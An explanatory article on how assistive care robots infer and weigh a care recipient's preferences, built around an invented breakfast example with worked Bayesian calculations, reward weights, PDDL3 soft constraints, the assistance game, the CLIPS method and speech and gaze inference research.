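# How assistive robots learn people's preferences to choose their plans, and which preferences they should follow

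## What assistive robots do and what it means to model a preference

An assistive robot helps a person, called the care recipient, with daily tasks such as feeding, dressing, fetching and tidying, often because illness, disability or age makes them hard. Nearly every such task can be done in more than one way. A spoon can come from the front or the side, a sleeve can go on fast or gently, and a cup can stand on either side of the plate. The best way depends on what the care recipient wants, so a robot that acts on its own needs a model of those wants and a method of working them out from what the person says and does. The tools for this come mostly from robotics and AI planning, and they borrow a good deal from how economists and psychologists describe choice.

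### Robots in use in 2026

Feeding robots are already on sale. The Obi, a small arm with a spoon and four bowls, is made for people who can chew and swallow but cannot use their arms. They press buttons to pick a bowl and to bring the spoon to their mouth. Infobae's *Un asistente en la mesa* (2026) puts the price at $8,000 to $13,400 and describes five Obis at two care sites in Victoria, Canada, where staff still supervise the meals. More adaptable feeding robots are still being tested. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a five-day home test, with two community researchers, of FEAST, which turns spoken or typed requests into changes to the robot's program. Robots that help people dress are still experimental. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), a robot arm pulled a vest, a shirt and a windbreaker onto seated participants while they moved their arms. *Wearing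 A Coat* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on a dummy and then on people.

The best-known fetching robot is probably Stretch, which has wheels and a telescoping arm. The newest model costs nearly $30,000 and can bring a water bottle and hold it while the person drinks through a straw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), although in the New Hampshire home the article describes, it mainly gives reminders. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, put an earlier Stretch in one user's home for twelve days. The user steered it with muscle signals from paralysed forearms. They note that many people have adopted robot arms that attach to a wheelchair, but that few other systems have been used repeatedly at home. Tidying robots are improving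 quickly but are not yet dependable. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review, rates bedroom tidying and laundry folding as "Validated in lab", a step short of pilot deployment. In September 2026 the robot company Figure reported that a humanoid running its Helix 2.5 model had finished 56% of whole chores in 30 homes that were new to it, compared with 9% for a similar model without the same pretraining (Gulf News, *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*). San Francisco residents can hire a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, but human technicians supervise it remotely and direct much of what it does, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

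The Obi feeding robot hardly needs a model of anyone's preferences, because the person eating chooses every mouthful. A robot needs such a model more when it does more work between instructions. For example, a robot that sets a whole table after a single request has to decide dozens of details that nobody mentioned.

### Ana's breakfast table

The example here is an invented household. Ana has little strength in her arms. She can lift a half-full cup and press a button on a tablet, but she cannot carry a tray or reach a high shelf. In her flat, a wheeled robot with one arm and a small tray on its base fetches things for her. Her daughter helps on most days, and a paid carer comes in the mornings.

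Suppose Ana asks an assistive robot for breakfast. Her goal is the state of the world she wants, which here is a table with a bowl, a spoon, a cup of tea, cereal and milk within her reach. A plan is a sequence of robot actions that reaches the goal. The robot must choose between candidate plans, such as loading everything onto its tray and unloading it beside her chair, or bringing the things one by one to the far side of the table and sliding each across. Ana's preference is her ranking of outcomes or of ways of reaching them. For example, she might dislike having the robot close behind her and accept a longer wait to avoid it. A robot can achieve her goal but still annoy her by getting her preference wrong.

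A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Ana's cup must end up within her reach, because otherwise she has no breakfast, however smoothly the robot worked. Closed cupboard doors are a soft constraint: she would like them closed, but she will give that up if it interferes too much with other things she wants. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for a kitchen robot in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*. Passing the cook every ingredient that the recipe requires is a hard constraint, and how often the robot opens the cabinets is a soft one. They assume that designers often know the hard constraints in advance, whereas soft constraints vary from person to person and over time. This assumption is reasonable for recipes but less obviously right in Ana's flat, where her daughter might want "no hot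 tea while Ana is alone" to be a hard constraint and Ana might not want it to be a constraint at all.

Even setting a breakfast table gives a robot many plans to rank. It can bring five objects in 120 different orders and arrange them in five places in 120 ways, which makes 14,400 combinations before counting differences in speed, route or noise. In the robotics doctoral thesis *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) uses table setting as an example of a chore with an almost endless range of possible preferences. Ana can't be asked to rank 14,400 plans, so the robot needs a compact description of her preferences from which it can work out a ranking.

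### A preference as a weighted sum

The most common compact description starts from features. A feature is a measurable property of a plan, such as its speed or its distance from the person. Suppose that three features matter to Ana, and that the two candidate plans have these values:

| Feature | Tray plan | One-by-one plan |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the table is ready | 4 | 8 |
| Times the robot passes close to Ana | 2 | 0 |
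| Cupboard doors left open | 1 | 0 |

Each feature gets a weight, which says how much one unit of it adds to or takes away from the value of the plan. The reward of a plan is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

Here φ (the Greek letter phi) is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights, and R is the reward, a number that is higher when the plan is better for the person. A rule that assigns such numbers is called a reward function. Suppose each minute Ana waits lowers the score by 0.5 points, and each close pass or open door lowers it by 1 point. The tray plan then scores −2 − 2 − 1 = −5, and the one-by-one plan scores −4, so the robot should bring things one by one. On a morning when Ana has a taxi coming, each minute might lower the score by 1 point instead. Changing that one weight gives the same two plans scores of −7 and −8,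 so the robot should use the tray.

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) expresses preferences this way in a simulator that trains robots on six care tasks, including feeding, dressing and bed bathing. Its preference score is a sum of weighted penalties. Spilling food on the person has a weight of 1.0, fast hand movement 0.25, pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target of the task 0.05, and clothing that pulls on the body 0.01. The simulator turns each penalty on or off depending on the task and adds the total to a separate score for completing the task. The speed penalty uses the sum of the speeds of the robot's two hands, so if each hand moves at half a metre per second, the robot loses 0.25 points at every time step. Each weight depends on the unit in which the simulator measures the feature, so the weights alone don't show that spilling is four times as bad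 as haste. The same weights apply to every simulated person, so they amount to a designer's guess about what people in general like. Other methods estimate the weights from one person's choices and corrections.

The weighted sum has two weaknesses that show up at Ana's table. One is that it leaves out anything not on the list of features. If Ana likes to pour her own milk but no feature records who poured it, a robot that pours it for her loses no points, whatever the weights.

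The other confusion is treating a hard constraint as one more preference. Suppose the designer handles reach by adding a feature that subtracts 3 points if the cup is out of Ana's reach. In a third plan, the robot leaves everything on the kitchen counter, which takes one minute, involves no close passes and leaves no doors open. At the ordinary penalty of half a point per minute, this plan scores −0.5 − 3 = −3.5, which beats both of the proper breakfasts. The designer can raise the reach penalty to 100 and hope that small savings never add up to that much. It is safer for the robot to rule out every plan that fails a hard constraint and compare rewards only among the rest. This confusion is why Narcomey and colleagues object to combining required and desired behaviour in a single number.

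### A preference as a soft constraint

The alternative they use comes from automated planning. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard notation for describing a planning problem to a computer program. A PDDL description lists the objects, the facts that can be true of them (the cup is on the table, the cupboard is open), the goal, and the actions, each with the facts it requires and the facts it changes. The program, called a planner, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal.

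The third version, PDDL3, lets the author of a problem add preferences about the course of the whole plan as well as its end. Suppose Ana likes to start on her tea while the robot brings the rest. In words, her soft constraint would read:

*Preference "tea first": if the bowl is on the table at any moment, then the cup was on the table at some earlier moment. Penalty for breaking it: 2.*

The planner must reach the goal, and among the plans that do, it looks for one with a low total penalty. If waiting for a slow kettle would delay everything else, the planner may serve the bowl first and incur the 2-point penalty. This matches the definition Narcomey and colleagues adopt, in which a preference is a condition on the course of a plan that the user would like met but will do without if meeting it is too burdensome or conflicts with something else.

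The total penalty in PDDL3 can also be written as a weighted sum of features, with one feature for each soft constraint that is 1 if the plan breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. PDDL3 adds a vocabulary for order and timing ("before", "always", "at the end"). It also keeps the goal separate, so tidying more cupboards can't make up for leaving the cup out of reach. Ana could read and dispute a PDDL3 constraint more easily than a weight of 0.25.

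Weights are still necessary because soft constraints can conflict. Narcomey and colleagues give the example of a kitchen where every cupboard is already open and the user wants the doors closed but also wants the robot to handle them as little as possible. The robot cannot fully satisfy both preferences. Their own method gives all such preferences the same fixed weight, which keeps the learning problem manageable but ignores how much the person cares about each one. They tested it on a simulated table-setting task with simulated users whose preferences were designed to be equally important, and there is no reason to expect that Ana's are.

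### Working back from what Ana does

Ana knows how much she minds waiting, but the robot has to infer it from evidence. It usually does this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities when evidence comes in. The robot multiplies the previous probability of each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities, called the posterior, are higher than before for hypotheses that predicted the evidence well and lower for those that predicted it badly.

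To apply the rule, the robot needs to know how probable each of Ana's actions would be if a given hypothesis about her were true. If it assumes that she always picks the option with the highest reward, a single mistake can permanently rule out the true hypothesis. When her hand slips and she presses the wrong button, that hypothesis gets a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it because zero times anything is zero.

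The noisy-rational model assumes instead that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × R(option))

P(option) is the probability that the person picks the option, and R(option) is its reward according to the hypothesis under test. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, which makes every result positive and gives higher rewards much more weight. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each result must be divided by the sum over all the options to get a probability. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) notes that the person becomes a perfect maximiser as β grows without limit and becomes indifferent to the rewards as β approaches zero. The formula is a common special case of a choice rule that the psychologist R.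 Duncan Luce published in 1959.

On the ordinary morning, the one-by-one plan is worth −4 to Ana and the tray plan −5. With β = 0 she picks the one-by-one plan half the time, with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. These probabilities depend on the rewards only through the difference between them. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known.

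Now let the robot consider two hypotheses: that Ana is patient (a minute costs her 0.5) or hurried (a minute costs her 1). Her daughter set the robot up and thinks that Ana is usually in a hurry, so it starts with 20% for patient and 80% for hurried. The tablet shows Ana both plans, and she presses "one by one". With β = 1, a patient Ana would do this 73% of the time and a hurried Ana 27% of the time. Multiplying and rescaling gives:

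P(patient) = (0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27) ≈ 0.40

A second press of the same button on another morning takes the figure to about 65%. If the robot had assumed β = 3, a single press would have taken it to 83%, the same figure that three presses reach with β = 1. Choosing β means deciding how much weight to give each of Ana's presses. She has to repeat herself all week if β is too low, but a value that is too high lets one slip of a weak hand overturn what the robot had correctly learned.

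A deeper problem is that the model treats errors as random and rarer the worse they are, whereas many human errors have a pattern. If the left-hand button is easier for Ana to reach, she will press it too often whatever it offers, and the robot will mistake the habit for a preference. Narcomey and colleagues connect their version of the formula with the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people choose with the information and computing capacity they have. His idea covers much more than slips of the hand, and a single number can't capture it.

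### The assistance game

So far, Ana has only been a source of evidence. But she knows the robot is watching, and she can act in ways that make her preferences clearer. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed a model of how both the person and the robot act. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is now often known as the assistance game. It is a game in the mathematical sense that what each party gets depends on what all of them do.

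Fisac and colleagues' model has a set of possible states of the world (where the cup is, where the robot is), a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. It also has a set of possible objectives, Θ, one of which, θ, is the true one. A reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) gives the value of the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R in state s if the objective is θ. The remaining parts are starting probabilities over states and objectives, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ.

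The robot's uncertainty about θ gives it a reason to defer to Ana without a separate instruction to do so. If the robot is unsure of her reward function and she pushes the cup away, the push is evidence about the quantity it is trying to maximise, so it may do better by waiting, watching or asking before it acts. A robot that is certain it knows her reward function has no reason to stop. By Bayes' rule, a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever happens, so under the noisy-rational model the robot can only interpret the push as a mistake. Ana gains by acting informatively, because a better-informed robot serves her better.

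Fisac and colleagues simulated a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. Both dishes use tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. At one point the human waits. If the robot assumes she acts as though it already knew the recipe, it learns too little from the wait to infer that she wants soup. If it assumes she chooses her actions partly to inform it, it infers that she would have added spinach by now if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time when both reasoned this way about each other, compared with 46% under the standard method.

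These simulated humans follow the formula that the robot assumes, which is the most favourable case. The gain also depends heavily on β. At β = 1, where the human's actions were very noisy, success was 29% with mutual reasoning and 24% without it. This small gain matters because some care recipients can only give noisy signals. Conventions are another difficulty, because more than one can be consistent. Fisac and colleagues point out that if a person presses a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button to ask for a red one, the reverse pairing is equally consistent, provided both sides expect it. Exact solutions also become impractical when the kitchen has more than a few ingredients.

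The robot's uncertainty protects Ana only while it lasts, and only over the objectives the designer put into Θ. If Θ omits her wish to pour her own milk, the robot can become increasingly confident in the wrong objective and so have less reason to consult her. The game also has a single principal, the person on whose behalf the robot acts. Ana's daughter and carer appear in it only as part of the surroundings. Versions with several principals need a further rule for combining what those people want.

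Three questions remain. The first is what Ana wants, judging only by her words, glances, facial expressions and choices. The second is which of the candidate plans serves that want, and when the robot should ask before picking one. The third is which wants should count if Ana's own conflict, or if her daughter and her carer want something else for her. With better inference, the robot can learn more about what each of them wants, but not whose wants should take priority.

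## Inferring what a person wants from speech

People can tell an assistive robot what they want, which makes speech seem the easiest evidence for it to use, but ordinary requests leave out much of what the robot needs to know. If Ana says "get me the cup" in a kitchen with two cups, the robot can't tell from her words which one she means. If she says "clear the table so I can work", she gives the purpose but doesn't say which things to wash, put away or leave. Neither request covers how the robot should move, such as whether it may pass close behind her chair. A robot that reads requests literally looks for an object or action that fits the words, so it has no reason to prefer one when several fit and nothing to do when none does.

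Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave out of instructions. Fifty people watched demonstrations of 15 tasks and wrote the instruction they would give another person for each, 750 in all. Instructions averaged 9.1 words for one-step tasks and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps. As the number of steps grew, the share of actions, objects and destinations that people named explicitly fell from 89% to 27%.

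Xu and Wu then tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, on 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Success fell to 26.9% when the instruction left out the objects and destinations, and to 22.8% when it gave only a purpose, such as wanting things sorted by colour. Describing an object or place indirectly ("the bin on the left") lowered success by less than 3 percentage points. So the model could usually find what a phrase referred to, but it was much worse at working out an aim that nobody had stated. It also failed most of the time with complete instructions, so missing information explains only some of its failures. Xu and Wu scored whether the task got done, so a robot could pass every test and still do things in a way the person disliked.

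To interpret speech pragmatically, a robot uses all the information it has about the situation, including what the person has just done, to infer what goal would lead them to say those words. Gaze and gestures that accompany speech also help. *HEIR* (2026) found that three models interpreted requests better with camera views and gaze than from the words alone.

### Which cup Ana means

Suppose Ana has a tea cup and a small medicine cup, and before she speaks the robot thinks she is equally likely to want either. She says "get me the cup". The robot estimates that she would say this with probability 0.8 if she wanted the tea cup and 0.4 if she wanted the other one, which she often calls "my medicine cup". Bayes' rule gives:

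P(tea) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The medicine cup gets the remaining 0.33. Ana then moves toward the medicine cupboard. She would do that with probability 0.2 if she wanted tea and 0.9 if she wanted her medicine, so the robot updates again:

P(tea) = (0.67 × 0.2) / (0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The medicine cup is now the better guess, with a probability of 0.69. The words favoured tea by 2 to 1 and the movement favoured medicine by 9 to 2, so together they favour medicine by 9 to 4. The result would have been the same if Ana had moved first and spoken afterwards. A robot that used only the words would have brought the tea cup.

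In this reasoning, called inverse planning, the robot works back from what someone does or says to the goal that would explain it. The arithmetic is easy once the robot has the four likelihoods, but they are hard to get because nobody can write down in advance how probable every possible sentence is for every possible goal.

### How CLIPS gets a likelihood from a sentence

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, offered a solution that they called cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). It treats the situation as an assistance game in which the person can talk, and it simplifies the game by assuming a particular kind of person: one who plans for both parties and then says part of the plan aloud. In Ana's kitchen it would work like this:

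1. **Goal prior.** The robot lists the possible goals and gives each a starting probability. In the tests, all goals started equal.
2. **Joint plan.** For each goal, the program works out what Ana and the robot should both do. It assumes that Ana has such a plan in mind and expects the robot to play its part. Her choices follow the noisy-rational model, with the estimated cost of reaching the goal in place of the reward, so cheaper actions are more likely.
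3. **Utterance.** At each step Ana speaks with some fixed probability. If she speaks, the program looks a few steps ahead in the joint plan, picks out the important actions and puts a random few of them into a command, such as "robot hands Ana cup 2". The command is short because long sentences take effort.
4. **Likelihood.** A large language model, a program trained on text to predict which words come next, sees some examples of commands paired with everyday wording. It then supplies the probability that a given command would come out as the exact sentence that Ana spoke.
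5. **Belief update.** The robot applies Bayes' rule to every goal and plan, using the likelihood of Ana's words and of her latest action.

Several commands could lead to the same sentence, so the fourth step adds up over all of them:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

The sign Σ means a sum over every command the plan allows. The program uses the language model only to estimate how naturally a sentence expresses a command, not to infer what Ana wants. The probability of any exact sentence is tiny, far below the 0.8 and 0.4 in the cup example, but this doesn't matter because the posterior depends on the likelihoods only through their ratio.

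The joint plan includes the robot's moves as well as Ana's, but only Ana's are evidence about her goal. The robot's moves came from its own program, not from her plan, so the robot should not update on them when it infers what she wants.

Suppose the robot has stood still since Ana spoke. Standing still has a likelihood of 0.1 under the plan for the medicine cup, because the robot should already be rolling to the high shelf, and 0.8 under the plan for the tea cup, because it could reasonably be waiting for the kettle. If the robot counted its own stillness as evidence, its probability for tea would rise from 31% to 78% just because it had been slow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an assistant making this error concludes, because it has not moved, that the person must want something that requires no help.

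They avoid it with the do-operator, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks a quantity as set from outside, so the program does not infer possible causes from it. The update at each step then has terms for Ana's words and her action, but none for the robot's action. Her reactions to the robot's action still count, because they are her own actions.

### What CLIPS achieved in 2024

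Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in a gridworld, a simple world made of squares, and on 25 problems in a simulated home. In the gridworld, the person wanted one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and the robot could help by fetching keys or opening doors. In a typical home problem, the person put three plates on the table and asked, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot had to infer that the person wanted three of each. The results table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

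| Method | Gridworld | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (words and actions) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Inverse planning from words alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Inverse planning from actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested |

A blind guess among four gems would give each a probability of 0.25, so actions alone were barely useful in the gridworld, but they helped a lot when the program combined them with words. Nobody could have scored 1, because some puzzles lacked enough evidence to single out one gem. The 100 human raters each judged 15 of the gridworld puzzles, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of CLIPS.

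The comparison with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, was a weak test of such models because GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation and no solved examples. The problems also suited CLIPS, because the researchers wrote the requests and a simulated person then carried out the plan. A real care recipient might ask for a cup without having thought about what the robot should do next.

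The most serious limit is that CLIPS needs a list of all the goals in advance. This is practical for four gems, but not for everything a person might want in a kitchen. If Ana wants the cup to water a plant, and that goal is not on the list, the robot will still put the probability that she wants her medicine at 69%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal, plan and command becomes impractical as their number grows, and they suggest focusing on the most likely ones. That would save computing time, but the program would still miss any goal it could not generate.

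### Inferring goals without a list

Newer vision-language models can in principle avoid the list by writing the goal in their own words. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this. The researchers work at Meta, which makes smart glasses, and wanted to build an assistant that could infer what its wearer wants before hearing a full request. In 29 hours of recordings, 348 participants wearing camera glasses acted out scripted situations, such as holding something they might want to recycle. Each of the 3,477 recordings came with a known goal, audio, simulated data from the wearer's phone apps and a history of earlier recordings.

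When the models chose among four similar goals, the best model was right 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When the models had to write the goal, the best one, GPT-4.1, produced a relevant goal 55% of the time, counting borderline answers as half. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

Sound helped more than app data or history. For example, one man said he was looking for his keys, but the speech recogniser returned an empty transcript, so the model missed his goal. The 55% figure is not a good estimate of how a 2026 robot would do in Ana's kitchen, because about two thirds of the goals in the recordings were searches for information and the models are from mid-2025 or earlier.

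The gap between choosing a goal and producing one also appears in newer work. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one vision-language model proposes candidate goals from a video and a second picks the best. Given five answers to choose from, the second model was right 85% of the time on test videos, compared with the 78% that earlier researchers had reported for people. Without the answers, the full system's descriptions shared few words with the correct ones, and its score for shared words (19.2) was no better than that of a smaller model without the extra training (19.8). Word overlap is a harsh measure, since "make coffee" and "prepare a hot drink" have no words in common. But the results suggest that much of the system's accuracy depends on having the right answer among the options, which a robot at home would not be given.

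Vague requests remain hard even when a model is given full information about the scene. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of a household, a person's recent actions and a request such as "hand me the dusty one". GPT-5 found the right object just over 80% of the time when the request could be taken literally. When it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, success dropped to 18%, and to 7–8% at the two hardest levels. Neither telling the model to work out the person's goal before choosing an action nor adding generated pictures and stories of the scene made a significant difference to which method did better. Some of the hardest requests have no certain answer without knowing the person's preferences, the model had only one attempt and could not ask questions, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Still, the drop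 matters because people often hint at what they want instead of naming it.

When the words and the scene disagree, models tend to go with the words. *EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on first-person videos with dialogue, asking what was happening or what should happen next. Average accuracy was 63.0% when the words and the video fitted together and both were needed. It fell to 18.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when the words contradicted the video. Removing the misleading words raised accuracy by 34 to 43 percentage points in four of the models, so they could often interpret the video but relied on the misleading words instead. In the cup example, by contrast, Ana's movement outweighed her words because it was the stronger evidence.

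A robot also has to consider what the speaker can see. If Ana asks for "the small cup" and the smallest one is behind a closed door, she probably means the smallest one in view. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models a psychological test of this ability. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models answered from their own viewpoint instead of the speaker's on 78% of trials, a pattern more typical of children than of adults. Several did much better when they reasoned first.

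### Whether explicit inverse planning still helps

If large models can propose goals in plain language, a robot might no longer need a separate program that plans for each goal and compares the plans with what the person did. The main advantage of such a program is that it represents the person's beliefs and desires as separate quantities, which a designer can inspect and change. Its main weakness, as *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) explains, is that someone has to specify by hand how the world works and how people choose, and accuracy can fall when real people behave differently.

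One response is to let a language model write the specification. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a small vision-language model turned instructions and pictures into a planning problem in PDDL, and a separate program did the Bayesian inference. The system's judgements about what simulated characters wanted and believed were closer to people's judgements than those of o3, a much larger OpenAI model. They were also closer than the small model's own answers when it wrote the same specification but did without the separate program, which indicates that the explicit inference improved the judgements. The tests used grid puzzles and measured agreement with people's judgements, not success at helping anyone.

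Explicit inference is slow, though, because the program has to plan separately for every goal it considers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moved that work into training. Their model watches a person act and writes down several hypotheses about the person's goals or beliefs, each with a probability. A planner or a language model then estimates how well each hypothesis explains the actions, and training rewards the model according to this formula:

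reward = Σ q × log(likelihood × prior) − Σ q × log q

In this formula, q is the probability that the model gives to a hypothesis, log is the natural logarithm, and each sum runs over all hypotheses. The first part is higher when the model puts its probability on hypotheses that are plausible and explain the actions well. The second part is higher when the model spreads its probability across more hypotheses, which discourages it from putting nearly all of it on one hypothesis too early.

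The formula gives its highest value when the model's probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior. In the cup example, if 0.67 and 0.33 are the probabilities before Ana moves and her movement is the evidence, answering 31% tea and 69% medicine scores −0.84. An even split scores −0.92, and certainty about the medicine cup scores −1.20. The model can therefore learn to give the same answer as inverse planning without anyone labelling what people were thinking.

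Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that language models alone were not good enough at these inferences in gridworlds and simulated homes, and that explicit inverse planning was more accurate but slow and required a lot of computation. The trained models were faster and more accurate than the explicit methods. They learned from actions, not speech, so the result does not show that the same training would help a robot with Ana's request.

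In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), people built a block structure with a robot arm while talking to it. The person and the robot each saw a different view of the target. A language model predicted what the person would do under each possible target and compared those predictions with what the person had done. Pairs finished in fewer steps and people trusted the robot more than when the same system ran without that comparison. Only five graduate students took part, which is too few to estimate how large the benefit would be for other people.

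Inverse planning therefore still seems useful, but more as a way to train or structure a language model than as a separate program with hand-written goals. The evidence for it is strongest for inferring goals from actions. For spoken requests at home, the evidence comes mainly from CLIPS and small experiments, and a much stronger language model might reduce inverse planning's advantage.

### Impaired speech, aphasia and background talk

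All these methods assume that the robot knows which words the person said. But many care recipients have dysarthria, a group of speech disorders in which nervous system damage makes it hard to control the muscles used for speaking. It can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which also often leave people needing physical help. Robots therefore often have the most trouble understanding the people who would gain most from talking to them.

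*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial speech recognition services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

| Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
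| Typical speech | below 5% |
| Mild dysarthria, leading services | about 1–2% |
| Severe dysarthria, every service | above 51% |

The table shows that the severity of a person's dysarthria affects accuracy far more than the choice of service does. It doesn't show that services understand mild dysarthria better than typical speech, because the figure for typical speech comes from earlier research and only two of the speakers had mild dysarthria. Services built on large language models did no better than conventional ones on severe dysarthria. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its error rate on severely dysarthric speech from 60.1% to 52.9%, mostly because it stopped switching into other languages. The speakers wore microphones on their heads, so a robot listening from across a room would probably do worse.

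Training a recogniser on one person's voice can help, but recording enough speech is hard work for that person. The speaker in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) read fairy tales aloud for 92 hours, with long breaks because of the effort. The speaker then used the resulting recogniser in an app in everyday life, and correcting its mistakes produced another 8.8 hours of training data. A care recipient who tires easily may not manage even ten hours. Training on other people with dysarthria may reduce the burden. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) found that standard models made more errors when the speaker's disorder was clinically more severe, and that this link was weaker in models trained on dysarthric speech.

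A robot that is laying a table could use that context to infer that an unclear word is more likely to be "spoon" than "soon", but results so far are mixed. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), adding context corrected 17% of the words that a recogniser had missed because of a consonant and 20% of those it had missed because of a vowel. In one of the models, new mistakes cancelled out the gain.

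A robot can limit the damage from recognition errors by treating the transcript as uncertain evidence. Suppose Ana's speech were so severely slurred that her request for medicine was transcribed as "get me the tea". As before, both cups are equally likely at first, and she moves toward the medicine cupboard. If the robot trusts the transcript, it might give this transcript a likelihood of 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.01 if she wants medicine, and end up 95% sure of tea despite her movement. If it allows for frequent recognition errors, it might use 0.5 and 0.1 instead and end up 53% sure, which is close enough to even that it should look for more evidence or ask.

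Aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by a stroke, makes it hard to find or understand words. Someone with aphasia may say "fork" clearly but mean a spoon. A recogniser that writes down "fork" has a word error rate of zero, but the robot still brings the wrong thing. CLIPS would get this badly wrong, because its language model learned from ordinary text and would assign a very low probability to "fork" as a way to ask for a spoon. The robot would need to learn which words this person tends to swap, and give more weight to what the person does. Asking a question aloud may not help much if the person also has trouble understanding speech.

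Background talk can make speech harder to hear and harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues tested only the effect on interpretation, by adding written dialogue to their videos. Off-topic talk did little harm. Average accuracy was 41.5% with it, compared with 63.0% when the words matched the video, but removing it for four of the models changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. The questions were already hard to answer from the video. Talk that sounds like a request is a bigger risk. If Ana's daughter says "get me the cup" to Ana, the sentence is evidence about what the daughter wants, and a robot that attributes it to Ana will update its beliefs about the wrong person.

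## Inferring what a person wants from gaze, gestures and facial expressions

When an assistive robot cannot make out a person's words, it may still be able to use their gaze, gestures and facial expressions. Ana might look at the medicine cup before she asks for it, point to a shelf, or frown when the robot passes close behind her. Gaze and pointing help a robot work out which object or action a person has in mind, while facial expressions and head movements may show whether the person likes what the robot is doing. In laboratories, robots are now fairly good at identifying the object or action. Judging whether the person likes something is much harder, because people often don't show dislike and their expressions are easy to misread.

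### From a look to a robot action

People tend to look at an object before they reach for it. Many can also still move their eyes after losing the use of their hands and voice. ALS, for example, usually spares the eye muscles until late in the disease. Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Intent at a Glance*, describe GAMMA, a system that lets people direct a robot arm through gaze alone. If Ana wanted her cup on a tray, it would work like this:

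1. Ana wears glasses with one camera that films what is in front of her and others that film her eyes. Software estimates which point in the scene she is looking at.
2. The program finds the same point in the picture from the robot's own camera, using printed markers that both cameras can see. This step is error-prone because a gaze is a line through space and can pass several objects at different distances. Tay and colleagues therefore asked users to stay close to the robot's camera.
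3. The program counts a look only if it stays within 15 pixels for at least two seconds. Ana looks at the cup and then at the tray, and the program draws dots numbered 1 and 2 on the picture.
4. A vision-language model names the objects near the dots and infers what Ana wants done with them.
5. Other software outlines the cup and proposes nine ways to grip it. A vision-language model picks the grip that suits the task, and the arm moves.

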